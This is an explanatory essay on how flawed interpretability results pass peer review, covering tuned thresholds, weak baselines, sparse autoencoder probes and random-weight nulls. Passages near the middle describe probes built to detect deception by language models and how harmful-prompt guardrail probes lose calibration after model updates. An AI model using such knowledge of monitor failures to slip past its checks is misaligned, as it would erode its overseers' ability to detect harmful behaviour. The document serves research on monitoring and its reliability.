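# How errors in published interpretability results get past review, and which checks catch them

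## What an interpretability result claims, and what reviewers can see of it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks represent and how they compute their outputs. A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer below. The constants in that arithmetic (the weights) are set by a training procedure rather than written by hand, so even a network's developers cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Researchers run experiments to find out, and publish claims such as "this model represents whether a sentence is true". Some of these claims have rested on faulty analysis. Following one ordinary result from start to finish is the easiest way to see where the faults get in.

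### From inputs to a written claim

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chat model has an internal signal that it is about to refuse a request. This invented example follows standard steps.

The team begins by choosing inputs, say 1,000 requests, half of which the model refuses. This choice limits the result. If the refused requests are all about weapons and the rest are all about cooking, anything that separates weapons from cooking will look like a refusal signal. The *input region* of a claim is the range of inputs, layers and operating conditions on which the team tested it.

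Next the team runs the model on each request and records its activations. An *activation* is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the network computes at a given layer and token position. A token is a word or a piece of one. A mid-sized language model might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

The team then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from activations. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a linear probe at layer $\ell$ has the form

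$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}h_{\ell} + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the activation and training sets $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$. For a yes-or-no property, $W_{\text{probe}}$ is a single row of numbers, and the function $g$ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Scaled to length one, that row is a *direction*: a unit vector in activation space that, on the team's claim, carries the concept.

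The team fits the probe on some of the requests and scores it on *held-out data*, which the team did not use to fit the probe or to choose a threshold, layer or setting. *Leakage* occurs when information about the held-out data still reaches the fitted method. Near-copies of the same request on both sides of the split are enough to cause it.

Many papers report the score as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose three refused requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered requests score 0.5 and 0.2. The refused request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one refused and one answered request, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

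Unlike AUROC, accuracy requires choosing a *decision threshold*, the score above which the method answers yes. The probe gets four of these five requests right (80%) with a threshold of 0.6, but three (60%) with 0.45. A team that tries both on the test requests and reports 80% has used the same requests to choose the threshold and measure accuracy, so accuracy on new requests will probably be lower.

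Picking the layer with the best score can also inflate a probe's reported accuracy. Suppose the activations hold no refusal signal, and the team tests 32 probes, one per layer, on 200 requests, half of them refused. Each probe's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the accuracies were independent, the best of the 32 would be about 57% by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller. The usual remedy is to pick the layer on a separate validation set and score the held-out set once.

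Even a clean AUROC of 0.95 means little without a comparison. A *baseline* is a simpler method that the team scores on the same data with the same amount of tuning, such as a classifier that uses only the words of the request. If the word classifier also reaches 0.95, getting that score doesn't require the model's internals. A *null* is the distribution of a statistic, here the AUROC, when the claimed effect is absent. The team could estimate it by training the same probe many times on networks with random weights. A probe can score well above its null and still score below a baseline.

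So far the team has only observed the model. To intervene, it performs an *ablation*, removing a component or direction while the network runs to see what changes. For a direction $v$, the team computes $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which removes the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$. If the model now refuses far less often, that is evidence that $v$ affects refusal, provided that ablating random directions does not have the same effect. If nothing changes, the team needs a *positive control*, a case where it already knows the effect exists, to show that the measurement could have detected one.

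Some results use a sparse autoencoder or a circuit instead of a probe. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few learned features. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To *refit* is to train the probe, feature set or circuit again on changed or resampled data, which helps show whether a finding is true of the model or only due to chance in one sample.

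### What the finished sentence asserts

The team concludes, "The model represents refusal along a direction in layer 20 and uses it to decide." That sentence contains three claims: a probe can detect refusal from the activations, the model uses what the probe detects to decide whether to refuse, and, because the sentence sets no limit on the inputs, the finding holds for requests unlike the 1,000 in the study.

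A claim that a property is readable from a model's internals needs a held-out probe score well above the null, and above a baseline too if the team says the internals add something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a low score is ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of the opposite risk with a powerful probe, which may recover the property from surface patterns or by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels and reporting its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

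A probe can also detect a real property that researchers misidentify. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may do so by recognising individual words, since most words belong mainly to one category. Testing the probe on words absent from its training set would help show whether it does. Higher probe accuracy also doesn't mean that a property is more important. In the same paper's experiments on wav2vec2-base, a speech model, probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap does not show that the model encodes speakers more strongly than sounds.

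A probe score, however high, is the wrong kind of evidence for the claim that a model uses the information the probe detects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues explain why in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), using a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is whether two things go together, the middle rung is whether changing one changes the other, and the top rung is what would have happened in a particular instance had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. They also use refusal as their example. Activations that predict refusal may do so because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. An intervention can rule that out and support the claim that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not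 show that the team has found *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might do the same job.

Joshi and colleagues point to earlier work in which a linear probe scored well, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They find similar gaps with other tools. An SAE yields a set of features that reconstructs the activations well, but it may not be the only such set. Ablating a circuit establishes an effect only for the prompts and kind of ablation tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that authors should state in the paper what must be true for such an experiment to support its causal conclusion.

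Whether the model uses the signal a probe detects often seems not to matter. A company that wants an alarm for harmful requests needs a probe that fires at the right time, even if the model doesn't rely on the same signal. Joshi and colleagues discuss a "pragmatic" school of interpretability that judges methods by measurable results of this kind. But the alarm then depends entirely on the claim of generality, because it will run on requests that the study didn't include.

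A claim of generality needs tests on inputs unlike the original ones, such as other topics, phrasings and languages, or longer conversations. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit whose ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test set but which proved brittle when the inputs changed. The original measurement may still be correct after such a failure, but the claim was broader than the data supported. Authors sometimes extend a claim to other models as well. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats this as an open problem and proposes several respects in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to one in another.

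### What reaches the reviewer

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a conference reviewer is often the first outsider with a duty to check a paper's claims. Under the 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, that reviewer receives one PDF with up to nine pages of text and figures, followed by references, optional appendices, and a checklist on which the authors answer questions about their own methods. Authors may add a ZIP file of code and data of up to 100 MB, but reviewers need not read this supplementary material. Under the *LLM Policy* of ICML, another large conference, reviewers are expected to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices.

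A hundred megabytes is tight for this kind of work. An activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so the team in the example could send its layer-20 activations for all 1,000 requests in about 8 MB. To check how the team picked layer 20, a reviewer would need the activations from all 32 layers, which would take about 260 MB. The reviewer could instead run the model, but NeurIPS advises reviewers to run submitted code in an isolated environment because nobody has vetted it for security.

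On the NeurIPS review form, reviewers judge whether the submission is technically sound and whether the evidence supports the claims, and they rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Level 3, "fairly confident", includes the words "Math/other details were not carefully checked", and the form sets no minimum confidence for recommending acceptance. A paper can therefore be accepted even if every reviewer reports that they did not carefully check the details, which is a good reason to measure how many errors reviewers find instead of assuming a figure. If a reviewer asks for a missing baseline, the authors may report new results in a text reply of up to 10,000 characters, but they may not revise the paper at that stage or upload files. They may send a link to code only if the reviewers ask for it.

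Checklists cover part of the gap. In its 2022 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had specified their data splits and hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose rather than ones learned in training), and how they chose them. Authors could explain that they had not released their code because it was proprietary. According to the 2026 handbook's guidance to reviewers, a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. IJCAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, goes further in its 2026 checklist, asking for the number and range of values that authors tried for each setting and the criterion they used to select the final one. Of these checklist items, that one comes closest to covering the invented team's choice of layer and threshold.

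Unless a paper reports how the team reached its result, reviewers can't see much of what matters. "We use layer 20" is true whether the team chose that layer in advance or tried all 32 layers on the test set. The submitted script may contain the threshold as a constant, 0.6, without the search that produced it. Reviewers also can't see the requests that the team dropped, ablations that changed nothing, or a second fit that gave a different direction. A missing baseline is easier to catch because the results table shows that it is absent, but the reviewer has to think of it first.

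### Versions, errata and withdrawn claims

Many results reach readers before any review. A *preprint* is a paper that its authors post publicly without waiting for peer review. Machine learning preprints usually appear on the server arXiv, and NeurIPS accepts submissions that are already online as preprints. arXiv describes each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record in its help page *Submission Version Availability*. Authors who find an error can post a replacement, which gets the next version number and is shown to readers by default. In *To replace an article*, arXiv asks them to say what they changed in a comments field. A citation without a version number can therefore lead to a text that no longer contains the cited value.

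Authors can also withdraw a preprint. According to *Withdrawing an article*, this creates a new version with a public reason for the withdrawal and no full text, while the earlier versions stay readable.

The ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics papers, defines three ways to handle errors in a published paper in *Requesting Corrections* (2025). An *erratum* is a short note to be read alongside the original. A *revision* replaces the text, usually without highlighting the original's errors. A *retraction* is for serious, unrecoverable errors that drastically affect the findings, and the Anthology stamps every page of a retracted paper "RETRACTED". The original stays available in all three cases. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a standard from an international committee of medical journal editors, similarly prescribes a correction when the conclusions still hold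 and says that errors that invalidate them may require retraction. It also allows a journal to retract a paper and republish a corrected version when honest mistakes change the conclusions.

Withdrawing a claim is a separate act, in which authors state publicly, in a new version, a later paper or a blog post, that they no longer stand by it. The paper may stay in place with its other results intact, and no editor has to be involved. Much of the correction in machine learning happens in this informal way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, argue that the conferences have no robust process for correcting errors in papers they have accepted. A critic can submit a failed control as an ordinary paper, but the 2026 reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS require work in the "Negative Results" category to be surprising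 and to change how people understand an important question. A failed control might meet that requirement if the original finding is famous, but probably not if it is obscure.

Each of the seven cases below has a documented original number and a documented correction or failed control, sometimes from the same team and sometimes from another. Several are preprints that had passed only their authors' own checks. Choosing cases this way favours errors that somebody could find, usually because the model, data or code was available and someone looked again. It leaves out errors that nobody has looked for and results that held up on a second look, so the selection cannot show how common such errors are.

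## Tuned thresholds and missing baselines: the case of sparse autoencoder probes

A team that chooses its decision threshold on the test data will usually report an accuracy above 50%, even if the probe's scores are pure noise. The size of the excess depends on the number of examples and on how many other choices the team makes using the test data.

### What a free threshold adds to noise

Take a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of positive examples that score below the threshold $t$, and $F_0(t)$ the share of negative examples that do. A method that answers yes at $t$ or above gets $1 - F_1(t)$ of the positives right and $F_0(t)$ of the negatives, so its accuracy is

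$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - F_1(t)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,F_0(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[F_0(t) - F_1(t)].$$

The team may also be free to choose the sign, meaning that it decides after seeing the results whether a high score or a low one counts as a yes. Reversing the sign swaps $F_0$ and $F_1$ in the last bracket. The best accuracy over all thresholds and both signs is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{D}{2}, \qquad D = \max_t |F_0(t) - F_1(t)|,$$

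where $D$ is the largest gap between the two classes' cumulative score distributions. Statisticians call it the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

If the scores are noise, both classes have the same score distribution, but two finite samples from it still differ, so $D$ is above zero. For large $n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per class, $D\sqrt{n/2}$ has a mean of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\ln 2 \approx 0.869$ and a 95th percentile of about 1.358. With 50 examples per class, $\sqrt{n/2}$ is 5, so $D$ has a mean of 0.174 and a 95th percentile of 0.272, which correspond to accuracies of about 59% and 64%. The exact accuracies for samples this small are lower by less than a percentage point. Fixing the sign in advance lowers the average accuracy to about 56%.

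Now let the team also choose among 20 layers, all of them noise and all independent. The best layer stays below a given level only if all 20 do. The median of the best is therefore the level that a single layer stays below with probability $0.5^{1/20} \approx 0.966$. In the upper tail, $D\sqrt{n/2}$ exceeds $x$ with probability of about $2e^{-2x^2}$, which puts that level at $x \approx 1.427$. Then $D$ is 0.285 and the accuracy is again about 64%. Larger test sets shrink all of these numbers:

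| Examples per class | One noise layer, average | One noise layer, 95th percentile | Best of 20 independent noise layers, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 54% | 57% | 57% |
| 500 | 53% | 54% | 55% |

Real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller. If all 20 gave identical scores, choosing among them would add nothing to the 59%. A team can measure the inflation in its own pipeline by repeating every choice with shuffled labels or a random-weight network.

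The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between methods. If the data were noise, a team that tried 20 versions of its own method and one version of a baseline would typically report about 64% for its method and 59% for the baseline. The gap disappears if the team tries as many versions of the baseline and uses validation data to choose among all the versions.

Inflation also occurs when the signal is real. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured it for a medical questionnaire by drawing simulated samples from a large database. Choosing the best cutoff on the sample itself overstated sensitivity (the share of depressed people whom the test catches) by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. The error in specificity (the share of people without depression whom the test clears) stayed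 within a point.

Being able to choose the sign can change results on real data too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a direction in activation space separates test questions from ordinary conversations. The paper sets the threshold on two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, by maximising sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals $F_0 - F_1$. On a third benchmark, one model with activations averaged over tokens had an AUROC of about 0.3, so the order of the two classes had reversed. A researcher who picked the sign on the third benchmark could have reported 0.7. The paper instead reports the below-chance accuracy and concludes that the sign depends on the benchmark.

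A badly placed threshold can also make a baseline look worse than it is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while linear probes on its activations scored 0.96. Most of the information had reached the output, even though this gap makes it look hidden. The margin between the model's output scores for yes and no ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but a constant offset kept every answer on the yes side. A similar offset was behind the failed preference probe in a later case.

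### An advantage that stronger baselines removed

An ordinary probe can use any combination of the thousands of numbers in an activation, whereas a probe on SAE features uses units that ideally each represent one concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted probes that generalise to unfamiliar data. They expected a probe on a few features of a good enough SAE to be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations.

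Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested a similar idea during a two-week research sprint in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They ran activations from layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 9B through a ready-made SAE. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 100 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes in the training data. They reported the results in a post on the forum LessWrong, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

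The post covered more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best of five baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When Kantamneni and Engels flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression, the standard linear probe, on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. They concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

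Kantamneni and Engels have since withdrawn that conclusion in a note at the top of the post. They write that SAE probes do not consistently beat baselines and are not a useful addition to the toolkit, and that logistic regression did as well as SAE probes even on the case studies that had excited them most.

The evidence for the reversal is in the full paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and telling AI-written text from human text. They compared SAE probes with logistic regression and four other baselines, choosing among ten settings for each baseline.

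They also changed how they counted success. A 27% win rate helps users only if they know beforehand which 27% of cases call for an SAE probe. In the post, the winner was the method with the higher test score, but users don't have test scores when they choose a probe. For the paper, the team chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. In this test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", they did this twice for each dataset, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what a user gains from having SAE probes as an option.

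With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The team had expected that, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation. The hope lay in four harder settings, where an ordinary probe might struggle to find the right direction:

| Setting | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
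| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Test prompts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings the validation data would not have resembled the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one of the failures on shifted inputs, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

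The comparison is imperfect. With very few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation score and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so validation data had little influence on which method was chosen. The team also chose the SAEs and the number of features after looking at test scores across the ordinary datasets, which they acknowledge as slight leakage. This leakage should help SAE probes, so it cannot explain why they lost. A direct comparison between the best SAE probe and the best baseline, without the quiver, also favoured the baselines.

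Three further results seemed to favor SAEs until the team strengthened the baselines. The first involved information spread over several tokens. In the main experiments, which used only the last token of each prompt, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised that to 19.6%. The team then added a comparable baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to weight, and used validation scores to choose between the last-token and whole-prompt versions of each method. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets for this test, but no whole numbers out of 60 give those percentages. They match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so the rise and fall probably come from a few datasets.

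In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. They took the highest value over all tokens for both the SAE features and the raw activations, which did not tune the two methods equally. Taking the highest value suits a feature that responds to one concept, but a single number in a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw activations pooled this way made poor probes. This weak baseline may explain the earlier result, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not confirm it because they had no access to Anthropic's dataset.

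The second result concerned CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The post presented this as something SAE probes had revealed about the dataset, but did not include the same search with logistic regression as a baseline. When the team ran that search, most of the sentences that logistic regression marked as ungrammatical but CoLA labelled as grammatical were also mislabelled.

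Part of the single feature's advantage on CoLA remained. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority vote as correct. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. On that 25%, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. However, the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse where the original labels were right. The votes are also uncertain, since the post reports that they changed with the wording of the prompt.

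In the third case, a feature separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones, a flaw in the data that the feature had exposed. To see whether a baseline could have found the flaw, the team ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

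The original claim appeared in a post that only its authors had checked, and they overturned it themselves within months. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues then appeared in the refereed proceedings of ICML 2025. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising SAE results had repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline, and that they had wanted SAEs to win. In the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues ask other researchers to put equivalent effort into optimising their baselines.

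The drop from 27% to 2.2% overstates the correction, because the first figure covers many training-set sizes and the second does not. The datasets, the SAE settings and the method for choosing a winner also changed between the post and the paper, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

### The remaining case for sparse autoencoders

Several people replied that probing is the wrong use of SAEs to test. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* imagined an ideal SAE that finds every feature a model represents, with no reconstruction error. It would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers, yet it might still do worse on this test than an ordinary probe, because the probe learns from labels exactly what the user wants to detect, while an SAE learns its features without any information about the task. On this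 view, the results matter to someone who planned to use SAEs for probing with little data, and much less to someone looking for features nobody has thought to label.

A commenter in the same discussion accepted that we can learn little about discovery from the results, but pointed out that they still show SAEs to be less useful for practical tasks. The commenter asked for evidence that discovering circuits makes some later task possible. That seems fair, since discovery needs a baseline as much as classification does.

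The commenter also objected to testing every dataset at one layer. A concept might correspond to a few clean features at layer 12 but not at layer 20, where an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. According to the reply, this choice does favour ordinary probes somewhat but probably didn't make a big difference. Running each method at several layers and choosing the layer on validation data would settle the question.

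Kantamneni and Engels see the strongest remaining case for SAEs in finding flaws in datasets. They found the flaws much more easily with SAEs than with logistic regression, because public tools already attach descriptions to SAE features. They also doubt that their baseline would find a spurious feature that was only the second or third most relevant one. They suggest testing how much interpretability work a person can finish in a short time, a test on which SAEs might do better.

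In a contrary result on probing itself, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets after several modifications, including turning each feature into an on-or-off value. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baselines in that comparison used only a single token. When they tried the on-or-off version themselves, it did worse than the original.

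### Thresholds fixed before the test

Anyone who deploys a probe has to pick a threshold. One way to do this without using the test labels is to score a set of harmless control examples and set the threshold so that only 1% of them reach it. With 1,000 examples, that is roughly the tenth-highest score.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published at ICML. According to the summary in Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), AUROC against control responses was above 0.998 for the one model tested, while the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate missed 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset. These numbers are compatible because a deceptive response is missed if it scores below the top 1% of controls. If 4% of deceptive responses do so, they can lower AUROC by as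 little as 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.0004. The threshold was set using the controls, so the 4% is not affected by the inflation calculated above. The 1% false-positive rate holds only for responses similar to the controls.

A threshold also holds only for the model on which it was set. In a preprint, Shire and Kim consider a company that attaches a probe to a language model to flag harmful prompts and sets the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. The company later replaces the model with a newer version but keeps the probe and threshold. Shire and Kim simulate this with 16 pairs of public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They test two of the pairs on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons.

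The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The share of harmful prompts flagged also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the change would have looked like an improvement if only detection had been reported. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, with detection falling from 74% to 37% and AUROC again almost unchanged.

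An update can raise a probe's false-positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose that harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts reach it. AUROC stays the same because the order of the prompts has not changed. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim recorded predictions in advance for 63 comparisons across models and layers. The changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the comparisons, while the change in mean alone did so in 73%.

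When Shire and Kim retrained the probe on the updated models, its AUROC changed by a median of less than 0.01. The updated models still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, which also supports the explanation that the old threshold was now in the wrong place.

Shire and Kim interpreted that result using a rule that a median change within 0.01, combined with a false-positive rate off its target, counts as damage to the threshold only. They disclose that they registered this rule after the result existed, so they label the finding descriptive rather than a confirmed prediction. Registering it meant making a dated entry in their own private repository, whose server log outsiders can see only on request. They also set the cut-offs for damage, a doubling or halving of the rate, after seeing the first scores. This matters for borderline cases because in four of the ten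 comparisons where the rate at least doubled, the range across repeated splits of the data extends below a factor of two. The jump from 1% to 15% does not depend on either choice.

The repair requires only scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It did not always restore the detection rate, which ended at 35% in the worst-affected Mistral case, below the original 40%. The stored prompts also have to be trustworthy. When the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts replaced ten of the 1,000, the new threshold rose above every harmless prompt's score, and the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

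## Findings that also appear in networks with random weights

A probe with a well-chosen threshold and a fair baseline can still detect something the network never learned, because the information was already in the input. Training the same probe on a network with random weights helps show when this has happened.

In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. They tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance threshold by chance.

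In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some principal components of its activations (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had not been trained.

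These two findings have different causes. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for the number of components they tested, as in the salmon study. Anyone who tests 100 unrelated components at the 5% level should expect about five to pass by chance. The probe can succeed without luck, because even a random network preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, and "terrible" is a good clue to a bad review. Such a probe would also work on new sentences and pass any correction for multiple tests. The error is to conclude from its accuracy that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

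Researchers had seen this pattern before. Méloux and colleagues cite papers from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered linguistic information from networks with randomised weights. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's answer. The maps could still look plausible after the weights had been randomised.

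The 2025 paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* began as a preprint. ICML's website has a 2026 entry for it, but the entry lists no track, session or workshop, so it doesn't show whether the paper passed the main conference's review.

### A test against random networks

Beating a coin flip is the wrong standard if a random network can do it too. Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks as the null. For a probe, the test has four steps:

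1. Run the method on the trained network and record a statistic, such as held-out accuracy. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Build $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the same method on each of them, training a new probe every time, and record the statistics $T_{\text{null}}^{(1)}, \dots, T_{\text{null}}^{(B)}$.
4. Count how many of these are at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$ and compute

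$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a probe on the trained network has an accuracy of 74%, and the team also trains probes on 99 networks with random weights. Most of those probes score between 65% and 72%, but three reach 74% or more. Then $p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04$, and the result passes at the 5% level. If 12 of them had reached 74%, $p$ would be 0.13 and the result would fail, even though the trained network's probe would still be 24 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance.

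The added 1 in the formula counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 4% chance of ranking in the top four. Without the added 1, a team that built only five random networks could report a $p$ of zero if the trained network ranked above all five.

The team must repeat every choice it makes on the random networks too. If it picks the best of 12 layers in the trained network, it must also pick the best of 12 in each random one. Otherwise, choosing among layers inflates only the trained network's result. The team could instead test the 12 layers separately and divide the 5% level by 12. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so the team would need at least 239 of them for any layer to pass.

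Méloux and colleagues write that the test is practical even for large models, because it requires no retraining and several kinds of null need at most one extra run of the model. At the 5% level, the formula guarantees only that no more than about one random network in 20 would pass, so their claim that full randomisation leaves no dead-salmon artefacts by design is too strong.

### Three probing results under the stricter test

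Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 randomised networks for each. With 20 networks, $p$ cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer therefore passes at the 5% level only if it does better than all 20, because $p$ rises to about 0.095 if even one does as well or better.

The team trained sentiment probes on 1,000 film-review sentences, using the average activation over each sentence at each layer of the ordinary, pretrained BERT. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. The gap did grow in the later layers, and a test with so few random networks can easily miss a modest difference. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment in training, but the comparison doesn't rule that out.

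The result for part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, partly held up when BERT was compared with random networks. On 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard set of labelled news text, probes were most accurate in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found. Those were the only layers where probes did better than on the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common label.

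The third task came from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), a refereed paper at the ICLR conference, which reported that linear probes can read the locations of places from a language model's activations. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of its experiments on Pythia-160m, a small public model, by predicting latitude and longitude from the activations on place names. They scored the probes with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for.

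For this task, Méloux and colleagues randomised less of the network. They kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors a language model looks up for each token, and randomised only the series of blocks that then processes them. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than guessing, with an effect size $Z$ of about 100. After the random blocks, $R^2$ was lower but still about 0.38 at the last layer.

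The trained model's final layers still score above this null, with a $Z$ of about 25. The $Z$ values of 100 and 25 describe different layers and different comparisons, so the drop does not show a fourfold reduction in one effect. A large $Z$ can also accompany a small improvement. For example, if the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, a gain of only 0.05 in $R^2$ would give a $Z$ of 25. Méloux and colleagues describe the trained layers as improving slightly on the random ones.

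They conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. The comparison with random blocks can't establish that on its own, because random blocks made location harder to read. Trained blocks could score higher just by losing less of the information already in the embeddings. Showing that they add something would require location to be easier to read from the final layers than from the embeddings. The experiment also covers only one small model, and larger ones may add more.

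### Why random weights leave the input readable

A random network still gives each token the same embedding wherever the token occurs. Write $e(x_t)$ for the embedding of the token at position $t$. If a probe with weights $w$ reads the average embedding $\bar{h}$ of a sentence with $T$ tokens, its score is

$$w \cdot \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e(x_t).$$

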